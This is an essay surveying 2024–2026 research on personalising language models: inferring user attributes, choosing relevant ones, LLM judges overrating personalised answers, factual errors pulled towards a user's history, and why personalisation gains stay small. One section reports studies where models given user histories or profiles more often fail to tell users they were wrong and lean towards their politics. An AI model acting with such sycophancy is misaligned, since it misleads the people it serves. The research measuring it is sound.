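In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) divided personalisation into three stages and collected about 19,000 human judgements on them. A system first infers lasting attributes of the user, such as "user is a Java developer", from past conversations. It then selects the attributes relevant to a new request, and finally writes an answer that uses them. The study's 550 real conversations came mainly from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The researchers treated each internet address in WildChat as one person.

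The researchers recruited three judges through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The judges read other people's conversations, so they had to decide what would suit a stranger.

For the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B listed the attributes of 47 real users and of 30 invented users from three benchmarks. The judges accepted, doubted or rejected each of 1,983 attributes. They doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations, compared with those of invented users. The judges agreed only modestly (Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement), so some of these attributes are a matter of opinion.

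GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 doubted or rejected attributes by what was wrong with them. Of these, 868 came from real conversations.

| Problem | Share | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The conversation excerpt doesn't support the attribute |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
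| Not a lasting attribute | 6.0% | It describes only the immediate task |
| Other | 3.7% | |

Here too, invented users make the task look easier than it is. The Language Interaction Lab team's blog post, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, says these problems barely exist in synthetic data. That seems too strong, since 357 of the 1,225 attributes came from invented users.

The researchers trained a small classifier on the human judgements to detect faulty attributes. In a test, it caught 93% of them, but about 41% of the attributes it flagged were sound. In a trial with 250 attributes, the system sent flagged attributes back to the extraction model for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

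### Which attributes people consider relevant

For the second stage, the researchers paired the real users' attributes with 41 requests from another dataset and asked human judges and five LLMs whether each attribute should affect the answer in any way. The human judges answered yes for about 20% of the 3,969 pairs, and the LLMs for 40% to 60%. Agreement was higher among the models (average kappa 0.60) than among the people (0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Most of the human judges would have left out more than 60% of the attributes the models selected.

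Even 20% may be high for everyday use, because the researchers had dropped any pairing of user and request for which Llama-3.3-70B found fewer than two potentially relevant attributes.

The models seem to treat attributes as relevant on the basis of very weak connections. For example, one request asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and one attribute described the user as creative. Qwen3-4B classified the attribute as relevant because the answer could mention how composers use modes. After training on the human judgements, its reasoning was that a basic definition should be the same for everyone. Training raised its F1 score from 0.417 to 0.641, compared with 0.515 for the best of the five larger models without such training. However, the trained model missed about a third of the attributes that people considered relevant, up from 6%.

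Standard retrieval did worse than any of the models, with F1 scores of 0.243 for BM25 and 0.384 for an embedding model. A personal attribute can matter without resembling the request, as when someone with asthma asks for a hiking plan.

### Whether people prefer the personalised answer

In the last stage, each of the five models wrote ordinary and personalised answers, using only attributes that most of the human judges had considered relevant. The judges saw two answers side by side, in random order, and rated their preference for each attribute. A rating of 1 meant a strong preference for the ordinary answer, 3 no preference, and 5 a strong preference for the personalised one.

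The judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers 3 or below, meaning they were no better than the ordinary ones. The average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, while Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B wrote worse answers when they personalised.

The test favoured the models, because people had already removed the irrelevant attributes. But it may also understate the value of personalisation. The users had not made these requests themselves, and a stranger may not recognise a detail that the user would appreciate. A stranger may also miss a detail that the user would find intrusive. The 54.6% figure is rough, since it comes from only 80 pairs of answers and three judges.

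### Why LLM judges overrate personalised answers

The five models also rated the answers. The table compares their ratings with the average human ratings.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

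All five LLM judges rated personalised answers more highly than people did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLM judges reward visible signs of personalisation. An answer that starts with "Given your interest in machine learning" looks personal even if the advice that follows is the same for everyone. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that named a user attribute, while people's ratings differed by only 0.03 points. Models that named attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward this more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five models.

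This can't explain all of the inflation. Claude rated answers that named an attribute 0.39 points lower and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, yet both still gave higher average ratings than people did. Since the models also marked many more attributes as relevant in the second stage, they may rate any use of personal information more highly than people do.

The correlations are low partly because people disagreed with each other, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. Llama's ranking of the answers may therefore be about as good as another person's, even though its ratings are far too high. Models trained directly on the human ratings still reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

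### How well LLM judges spot misuse of history

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on planted errors. Each of its 403 invented conversation histories comes with a correct answer and a faulty one. For instance, if a user first insists on online-only options and later prefers hybrid ones, a faulty answer could ignore the new preference or keep following the old one. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it uses the history correctly, neglects something that applies, or uses something that doesn't apply.

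Two human annotators judged 100 of these cases. The table shows how often people and models recognised each kind of error, and how often they wrongly objected to a correct answer. "Misapplied" covers outdated information and information given the wrong weight.

| Judge | Missed personalisation | Unwarranted personalisation | Misapplied | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
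| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

The widest gap is in missed personalisation, where each annotator caught 34 of 36 errors and Kimi K2.5 caught 23 (63.9%). That is only the best reported model result, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also tested but release restrictions kept its scores out of the public tables. Annotators missed almost half of the unwarranted uses. Kimi caught more of them, but it also flagged a quarter of the correct answers.

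Across the full benchmark, the models often mistook an error for its opposite, labelling 26.6% of the answers that neglected a preference as using information that didn't apply. In these cases, their explanations cited real parts of the history but gave them the wrong weight. Highlighting the relevant passages helped only slightly, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty.

When the models compared the correct and faulty answers directly, they chose the correct one in 89.0% of pairs. When they scored the answers separately, they gave the correct one the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. But the judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues overrated the personalised answer even though they saw both answers.

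### Judging with and without the user's profile

An evaluator who doesn't know the user may not see why a personalised answer is better. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 requests based on the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. The main test used two models as evaluators. One was a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a user would prefer, and the other simulated the user over several turns. The user profiles were much cruder than a text history, with seven broad categories including age group, region, education, device type and how often the user gives feedback.

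Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile. The reward model then compared the same pairs of answers with different information about the user:

- With the profile hidden, it preferred the ordinary answer in 62.5% of comparisons.
- With the true profile, it preferred the ordinary answer in 54.8%.
- A scrambled profile removed 57% of this shift, which implies a figure of about 59%.

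An evaluator that can't see the profile therefore underrates personalised answers, and more than half of the difference depends on having the right profile. But even with the right one, the reward model slightly preferred ordinary answers, possibly because most assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile. Those that shortened their answers most also lost the most comparisons.

Results varied widely between users. With the true profile, the reward model preferred the personalised answer in 62.8% of comparisons for users who give a lot of feedback of both kinds, but in only 39.5% for those who give none. Profiles were also more useful at the start of a conversation. The reward model preferred personalised answers 50.2% of the time without earlier dialogue and 41.2% with it, perhaps because the dialogue already showed what the user wanted.

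These results depend on how well the reward model represents real users. Hong and colleagues checked it on 800 pairs of answers with a recorded user choice. It predicted the choice in 76.9% of pairs without the profile and 81.9% with it, close to the 82.7% average for ten human annotators. The researchers inferred some of the choices by assuming that a user who asked for a new answer preferred the new one. The check is also weak evidence of how the reward model would judge answers written for a profile, which may differ from those in the logs.

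### What researchers thought of answers made for them

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues asked the intended users themselves. They built MyScholarQA, a system that writes literature reports for researchers. It infers a profile from papers the user selects and proposes ways to adapt the report to the user's question. The user can correct the profile and choose among the proposals before the system starts writing.

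Twenty-one computer science researchers each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They were satisfied with 73% of the items they assessed, which included statements in their profiles, proposed adaptations, and how the reports carried out those adaptations. They had no unpersonalised report for comparison and had removed or corrected poor suggestions as they went, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation.

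An earlier trial with five computer science students did compare personalised and generic output. All five preferred the personalised reports, but they liked the personalised and generic proposals about equally often. The personalised reports highlighted the passages that followed the user's choices, so the students could probably tell which ones were personalised.

In the interviews, the researchers found nine common problems that their automatic tests had missed. Profiles used the wrong technical terms for the user's field, or turned something from one paper into a claim about all of the user's work. Zhang and colleagues found the same overgeneralisation in chat histories. Some proposals would have made the report too narrow, and others strayed from the question. The most common complaint about the reports was that the added material was too vague to be informative.

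Four LLM judges then predicted which outputs the participants had liked, using the same material and six examples. None did significantly better than always giving the more common answer. A judge trained on many more examples might do better, but these results give little reason to trust an untrained one as a substitute for the user. Balepur and colleagues also surveyed 31 personalisation papers from a major 2025 language conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

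### Irrelevant personal detail

Personalisation can also make an answer worse than it would have been without any history. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested 13 models for three such effects in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026). The models received a profile with ten attributes (such as age, job, health and preferences), passages retrieved from invented past conversations, both, or neither. The researchers wrote the conversations to be related to the question but no help in answering it, so the test shows how models handle such history, not how often they encounter it.

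The table shows averages over the 13 models on scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| What the score measures | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal detail | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Not leaning towards the user's view | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

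For the first row, an LLM judge checked whether answers to factual questions included personal details that the questions didn't call for. The score of 100 without user information is almost automatic, since a model can't mention details it doesn't have. With a profile, models used a user's age or mood in the explanation, or turned a factual answer into personal advice. GPT-5.4-mini rarely did this, scoring 97.3 with a profile, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on standard maths and knowledge questions by up to 4.3 points in the three models tested.

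The profile probably does more damage than past conversations because it is always in the prompt, whereas the system retrieves those only when they appear to be needed. The profile also lists facts without the context in which the user mentioned them.

The second row concerns requests for advice. The researchers pooled the options that models suggested to 50 invented users and marked which would be useful to each. They then measured the share of each user's useful options that appeared in the answer. Profiles cut this share almost by half, and the omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Because the measure counts only options that suit the particular user, the answers left out relevant suggestions, although a shorter list can be easier to use.

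As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues had five models first check whether the answer needed the profile or the past conversations. With both in the prompt, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for leaving out irrelevant detail from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, far below its 71.3 without user information. The check seems to remove unnecessary mentions of the user more easily than it restores options the model has left out.

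### Factual mistakes pulled towards the user's past

A user's history can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. Someone who has often talked about Sydney might ask for the capital of Australia, for example, and be told that it is Sydney. In January 2026, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, proposed that this happens because the model doesn't keep personal and factual information fully separate. They write the model's internal state with a user's history as

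h′ = h + v

where h is the state without the history and v is the change that the history causes. If v overlaps with the directions that the model uses for facts, it can make a wrong answer more likely.

The evidence is a comparison of the model's internal vectors for answers written with and without history. The vectors differed more when the personalised answer was wrong than when it was right. This only weakly supports the explanation, because a wrong answer usually contains different words from a right one, and the vectors would differ for that reason alone.

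To measure the errors, the researchers built PFQABench from 500 questions about users' past conversations and 500 factual questions, with half of each kept for testing. They chose factual questions that resembled topics in a user's history but which the history couldn't answer. The remedy, called FPPS, works inside the model:

1. Find the layer where a user's history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
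2. Train a small classifier to estimate, from the state at that layer, the probability p that the history is doing harm.
3. If p is above a threshold, subtract v, which restores the state without history.
4. Otherwise, add γ(p − 0.5)s to the state.

Here, s points from the typical state for personal questions towards the typical state for factual ones, and γ sets the strength. When p is below 0.5, this step makes the model rely more on the history. The table shows accuracy with retrieved history, before and after the correction.

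| Model | Factual questions | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% → 80.4% | 35.6% → 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% → 79.2% | 35.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0% → 80.0% | 38.8% → 36.0% |

The correction recovered most of the factual answers and barely harmed the personal ones. However, the original scores probably exaggerate the problem. The prompt included an instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history", even when the question was factual and the history contained no answer. A model that followed this instruction would fail even if it didn't confuse personal and factual information. The classifier's task was also easy, since it may only have learned to distinguish encyclopaedia questions from questions about the user's life. A simpler remedy would be to omit the history from factual requests, or at least to drop the instruction to base answers on it.

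Sun and colleagues also simulated teaching, with small models as the students and larger ones as the teachers. Students learned less from teachers that had a user's history, and their accuracy was 10.5% lower on average. But these teachers were told to answer concisely from the history, while the others were told to explain each step in detail as if to a beginner, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the history. Outside developers can't apply FPPS to most commercial models because it requires access to a model's internal state.

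### Greater agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured it with real user histories. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, making an average of 90 queries each.

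The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with and without each student's history. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

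The table shows how often answers were sycophantic when the model had no history, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had the student's full conversations or a short profile written from them.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
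| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Some form of history made four of the five models more agreeable, and in three of them the stored profile had by far the largest effect. The Llama result is less certain because the model produced nonsense for 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the history does. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points respectively, after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the researchers think the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

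What the model knows about the user seems to matter more for political views. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference, but the match improved by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale when the model could correctly infer the student's politics from it.

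Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when the profile stated the user's preference directly. When they reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. Having the model reconsider its use of personal information reduced this bias, but it remained far higher than without user information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 99.8 without user information, 14.9 with a profile and past conversations, and 34.0 after reconsidering, where a higher score means less bias.

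Jain and colleagues propose training models to pick out relevant details more carefully, detecting when a model agrees too readily, and letting users adjust how much a long conversation influences the model. They didn't test any of these remedies in their study.

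## Why the gains are small: the explanations and their evidence

Once a model has learned a task, adding a user's history often raises its score by only a few points. One possible reason is that people answer so similarly that there is little to personalise. A user's history may also contain too few records, or records irrelevant to the request. The model may fail to use information that the history does contain, or it may be able to write an answer the user would like but unable to identify it as the best one. These problems need different remedies. More data won't help if people barely disagree, and a better retriever won't help if the model doesn't use the retrieved records.

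### People may differ little on the task

Personalisation can add little when users nearly always want the same answer, so gains should be largest where people disagree in predictable ways. Researchers have mostly measured such disagreement with ratings and surveys, in which many people answer the same question.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They fitted a regression of the form

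rating = effect of the text + effects of persona variables + remainder

The persona variables were facts about the rater, such as age and gender, and in some datasets also attitudes or habits. They explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 1.4%. For comparison, persona variables explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

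Adding persona variables to a prompt helped roughly in proportion to how well a regression could predict answers from the same variables. The tests covered 21 election survey questions, each tried with two sets of variables. Tulu-2-dpo-70b, one of the strongest models, captured about 81% of the variance that the regression explained. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often captured almost none.

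This supports the idea that gains depend on how much people differ, but persona variables mainly describe groups. In the ten rating datasets, between 25% and 70% of the variance came from neither the text nor these variables. That remainder could be random or could reflect each rater's own habits.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of such habits in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text on five tasks, three of which used the same data as Hu and Collier's offensiveness, politeness and sentiment tasks. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

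For raters who also appeared in the training data, the ID number improved predictions much more than demographics did, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. The small gain from demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, so the combination worked as an ID. The raters therefore had consistent habits that their demographics didn't capture, and in four of the tasks about 30 to 35 training ratings per person were enough for the model to learn something about those habits. For new raters, neither kind of information helped. An unfamiliar ID number would not be expected to help, but the lack of improvement from demographics suggests that the model had learned little about how they relate to ratings.

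### What digital twins reveal about individual differences

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives data about one person and predicts that person's answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and 1,784 took part.

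For each answer, they calculated accuracy as

1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

so a twin that predicts 6 when the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between predictions and answers across people, separately for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
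| None, answers by GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey history | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full history gave no significant gain in accuracy over demographics, but it did raise the correlation. Average error can fail to reflect what a model has learned from a history. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both gives an average error of one point, and so does predicting 3 and 5, but the second pair of predictions correctly puts the second person higher.

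*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether the correlations are low because people's differences are mostly random, and found that the differences are mostly stable. It used Twin-2K-500, the survey dataset from which the twins were built, whose participants had answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. For 49 of these questions, the researchers subtracted the average answer from each person's answer and split the resulting deviations into a stable part and noise. The stable part made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations.

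Twins based on GPT-4.1-mini explained only 5.28% of that variance. They were less accurate overall than a method that predicted the average answer for everyone (72.7 against 75.6 out of 100), although that method could use other people's answers to the same question. The little variance that twins explain does seem to reflect information specific to each person. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins explained 4.44% of the variance in deviations. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants, the figure never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 attempts.

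Small differences between people therefore can't explain the weak results in this survey. They may still explain weak results on other tasks, such as predicting LaMP's product ratings, where the score is usually clear from the review's text. Researchers could test this for headlines by asking several journalists to write one for the same article, then to write another a month later. If a journalist's two headlines were no more alike than headlines by two different journalists, there would be little to personalise.

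### One history may be too small

People can differ consistently and still leave too few records for a system to measure the difference. The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose users' average ratings have a variance of 0.1 around the population mean, and each user's individual ratings have a variance of 0.9 around that user's own average. A system has five ratings from one user and must predict the next. Its expected squared error depends on what it predicts:

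| Prediction | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 0.1 + 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the user's five ratings | 0.9 + 0.9/5 | 1.08 |
| Best blend of the two | 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.18)/(0.1 + 0.18) | 0.964 |
| User's true mean, if known exactly | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Predicting from only the user's own ratings is worse than ignoring them. A mean of five ratings has an error variance of 0.9/5 = 0.18, which is larger than the variance of 0.1 it is supposed to explain. The best blend gives the user's mean a weight of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or 36%, and the population mean the other 64%. Even perfect knowledge of the user's average would reduce the error by only 10%, and five ratings achieve about a third of that.

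With more records, the user's own mean catches up:

| Records | User's own mean | Best blend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.964 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.950 |
| 50 | 0.918 | 0.915 |

Statisticians call the blend partial pooling. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. Partial pooling pulls an estimate further towards the shared average when the person's history is short or noisy.

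In personalisation, a task-adapted model without user history resembles the population mean, and weights trained only on one user resemble that user's own mean. Methods that add a small personal correction to shared parts resemble the blend of the two. By this analogy, these combined methods should beat weights trained only on one user when histories are short, and the gap should narrow as histories grow.

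Several earlier results fit this prediction. With one record per user, PerFit's personal shifts made news categorisation worse than using no history, while LINEUP's shared factors made it better. Per-Pcs performed nearly as well as private adapters for randomly chosen users but much worse for users with long histories. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a system that predicts a new user's preferences by combining patterns learned from many people. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the compared methods, even with only one example from each new user.

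The analogy fits private adapters only loosely, because they start from the shared model and may stay close to it after a few training passes. This may be why OPPU's adapters did not worsen results after training on a single record.

Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for the small gains of the digital twins, which had answers to more than 500 questions. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full history worked about as well. Shortening the same users' histories by different amounts would test the explanation directly. The amount of data is a limit if the gain is still rising at full length, but something else is limiting the system if the gain levels off early.

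### The model may not use what the history contains

If a model fails to use useful information, another method should get more out of the same records. Ahn and colleagues applied ridge regression, a simple linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting, to the records used to build the twins. It explained 15.35% of the variance in people's deviations, almost three times as much as the twins did. In the newer studies the figures were 9.00% and 4.44%.

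The history therefore contained information that the twins did not use. But the regression had also trained on other participants' answers to each question, from which it learned how the survey records relate to that question. The twins had no such examples, so some of the gap reflects a lack of task adaptation.

Peng and colleagues found that their twins stayed close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.175 from those GPT-4.1 gave without personal information, and by 0.252 from the real person's. Twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. But this narrow range is weak evidence of neglect, because the best blend in the illustration also varies less than people's actual ratings. It adjusts only slightly when the evidence is weak.

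More varied predictions aren't necessarily better. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variance it recovered from people's stable, question-specific differences fell from 4.31% to 1.71%.

Another test changes how the information is presented but not the information itself. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, used a language model to reorganise each survey history into a profile with three headings, covering the person's background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. For 100 people, this raised accuracy over the raw history by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and by 1.19 with GPT-5.4-mini. Since the profiles came from the same answers, the models had not been making full use of the raw history. The gain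 was small, though, and the overall improvement over an ordinary summary of the same length was significant only for GPT-5.4-nano.

Models also struggle to use samples of a person's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave language models a few texts by an everyday author and a summary of what a new text should cover. Tests with authorship-recognition software showed that the models had difficulty imitating the author's style. The models may fail to reproduce a style that is present in the examples, but a few samples may also show the style incompletely.

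Training can help a model use a person's history. On review tasks, Soni and colleagues found that adding an author's other reviews lowered the scores of the original Llama with frozen weights. After training on text grouped by author, the model scored higher with those reviews than the original had without them. On vague searches in the shopping study, a small model trained on past searches and purchases gained far more from history than GPT-5.2 did.

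General ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues found that twins built with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variance in deviations than those built with GPT-4.1. Instructions to reason step by step didn't improve on GPT-4.1's result either. A fairer test of neglect would train a language model and a simple regression on the same histories and the same answers by other people. If the regression still predicted better, the language model would be failing to use information in that data.

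### The history may be off-topic, ambiguous or out of date

A long history can contain nothing relevant to the current request, so gains should depend more on how relevant the records are than on how many there are.

Ahn and colleagues split people's stable differences further, into a general tendency to give higher or lower answers and differences specific to each question. The general tendency accounted for 6.4% of the variance in deviations, and the question-specific differences for 54.8%. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and knowing one preference wouldn't reveal the other.

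In the illustration with five ratings, the between-person variance of 0.1 is close to the share of variation due to people's general tendencies, which the researchers put at 6.4% in this survey and 13.4% in the newer studies. A system that learns only a user's average can therefore gain little. Records closely related to the question could reveal much more, because some of the variation around that average is predictable.

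A person's earlier answer to the same question is the most relevant record possible. Such answers recovered 58% of the stable question-specific differences, while the twins recovered about 10%. The twins did better on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about support for policies, they recovered question-specific differences that made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations, out of an available 55.7%. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered only 0.4% out of 49.7%.

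People's answers were about equally stable in both groups, so the contrast must come from the histories or from how the model used them. The histories included party and political ideology, which help predict views on policy. Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison can't show whether the other information was missing or the model failed to use it.

The earlier news test also fits this explanation, since a journalist's history helped mainly when it included articles from the right category.

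One remedy is to select evidence separately for each kind of prediction. The system in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) learns which survey answers should influence a prediction and in which direction. For a pricing task, it identified two traits that mattered, restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands. The researchers tested it on 30 new people and 20 new products, but only on the pricing task, so it is unclear whether it would work for other kinds of question.

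Even relevant records can be ambiguous. In the shopping study, human evaluators picked the purchased product for only about a third of vague searches, so the records may often fit several products equally well.

Preferences can also change. LaMP's split by time tests models on people's later records but, as Bi and colleagues note, doesn't isolate cases in which a preference has changed. So its results don't show whether the gains last when preferences change. In the repeated survey, changes in people's general tendencies over about four weeks accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in deviations. Other changes between the two occasions accounted for 37.5%, but the data can't separate real changes of mind from careless or uncertain answers.

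Researchers could test whether relevance matters by giving a model the same number of records from the same person and changing only the records' topic. They could test whether older records are out of date by changing only the records' age, if they also asked people what they currently prefer.

### The system may not recognise the answer the user would prefer

A model can generate several answers to the same request, and one may suit the user much better than the rest. If the main problem is recognising that answer, a perfect selector should improve results a lot, while the system's own choice should improve them very little.

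Zhang and He tested this in *Test-Time Personalization* (May 2026). For LaMP's headline task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 30 candidate headlines per article, using retrieved examples of the journalist's work, and a selector chose one. The score was the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against the journalist's actual headline. A single candidate scored 0.129 on average, whereas always choosing the best of the 30 would have scored 0.230. The model could therefore write much closer matches than it usually did.

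The paper estimates the score after choosing from N candidates as

U(N) ≈ μ + ρσc√(ln N)

Here μ is the average candidate's score, σ is the spread of the scores, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the selector's scores and the real scores. Extra candidates don't help if ρ is zero, and they make the result worse if it is negative. Returns also diminish quickly, so going from 5 candidates to 30 increases the expected gain by only about 45%.

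The table compares selectors on the headline task. "Better" means closer to the journalist's own headline, as measured by ROUGE.

| Selector | Chose the better of two | Score with 30 candidates | Change from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 0.155 | – |
| Untrained LLM judge, Qwen3-4B | 49.9% | 0.157 | +1.3% |
| Untrained GPT-type judge, scoring one at a time | – | 0.144 | −7.1% |
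| Trained user-specific reward model | – | 0.179 | +15.5% |

The Qwen judge had a description of the user and compared pairs of headlines in a knockout tournament, but its choices were no better than chance. The reward model was trained on the individual journalist's history.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper gives different random baselines. Elsewhere the baseline is about 0.128, which would make the reward model's gain about 39%. Another part of the paper gives 0.134, which would make the GPT-type judge's 0.144 an improvement too. That judge also put the journalist's real headline among its top five 34.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, though it may have recognised professional writing rather than this journalist's style.

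To build each reward model, Zhang and He generated headlines for the journalist's past articles, scored them against the real headlines and trained a small model to predict the scores. With an ordinary loss function, the predictions had little or no positive correlation with the real scores for 20% of the journalists. The correlation was negative for 33% of the articles, so the model tended to give worse headlines higher scores for those articles.

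Their solution was to predict both a score m and a variance v, using the loss

½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

where y is the real score. When an example is hard to predict, the model can raise v, which reduces that example's influence on m. The log term stops it from doing this for everything. Together with an extra penalty for misranking good headlines, this reduced the two failure rates from 20% to 0% and from 33% to 8%. The final score rose from 0.139 to 0.179.

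These results suggest that headline writing is limited partly by how well the system recognises the better answer. However, the reward model learned to predict word overlap with one headline, so it may not choose what the journalist would prefer. Its choices scored 0.392 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.372 for random choices. The main comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the particular journalist, because it didn't include a pooled model trained with the new loss or swap reward models between users.

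The test covered the 30 journalists with the longest histories, and the method needed most of that data. When trained on 10% of each history, it scored 0.130 when choosing from 30 headlines, barely above random choice. When trained on half, it scored 0.141. A reward model for each user can therefore lack enough data, just as a private adapter can.

Asking users to rank several candidates themselves would be more informative. If they had a clear favourite and the system chose another, the system would have failed to recognise their preference. If they disliked all the candidates, the model would have failed earlier, when it wrote them. If they had no preference, personalising that request would help little.

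### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and several can apply to the same task. For the 49 repeated survey questions, the results of Ahn and colleagues allow a rough division of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer:

| Share of variance | What happened to it | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 38.8% | It changed between the two occasions | People's answers were inconsistent, or their views changed |
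| 45.9% | It was stable, but the regression couldn't predict it | The history lacked relevant information, or the regression was too simple or had too little training data |
| 10.1% | The regression predicted it, but the twins didn't | The twins neglected the history, or lacked training on the task |
| 5.3% | The twins predicted it | – |

Of the two middle figures, 45.9% is the stable share minus what the regression explained, and 10.1% is the regression's result minus the twins'. Both are rough, because the twins may have predicted some things that the regression missed. Still, neither method could predict the largest part of the stable share. For this survey, making better use of the same history might bring a useful gain, but more relevant records could help more.

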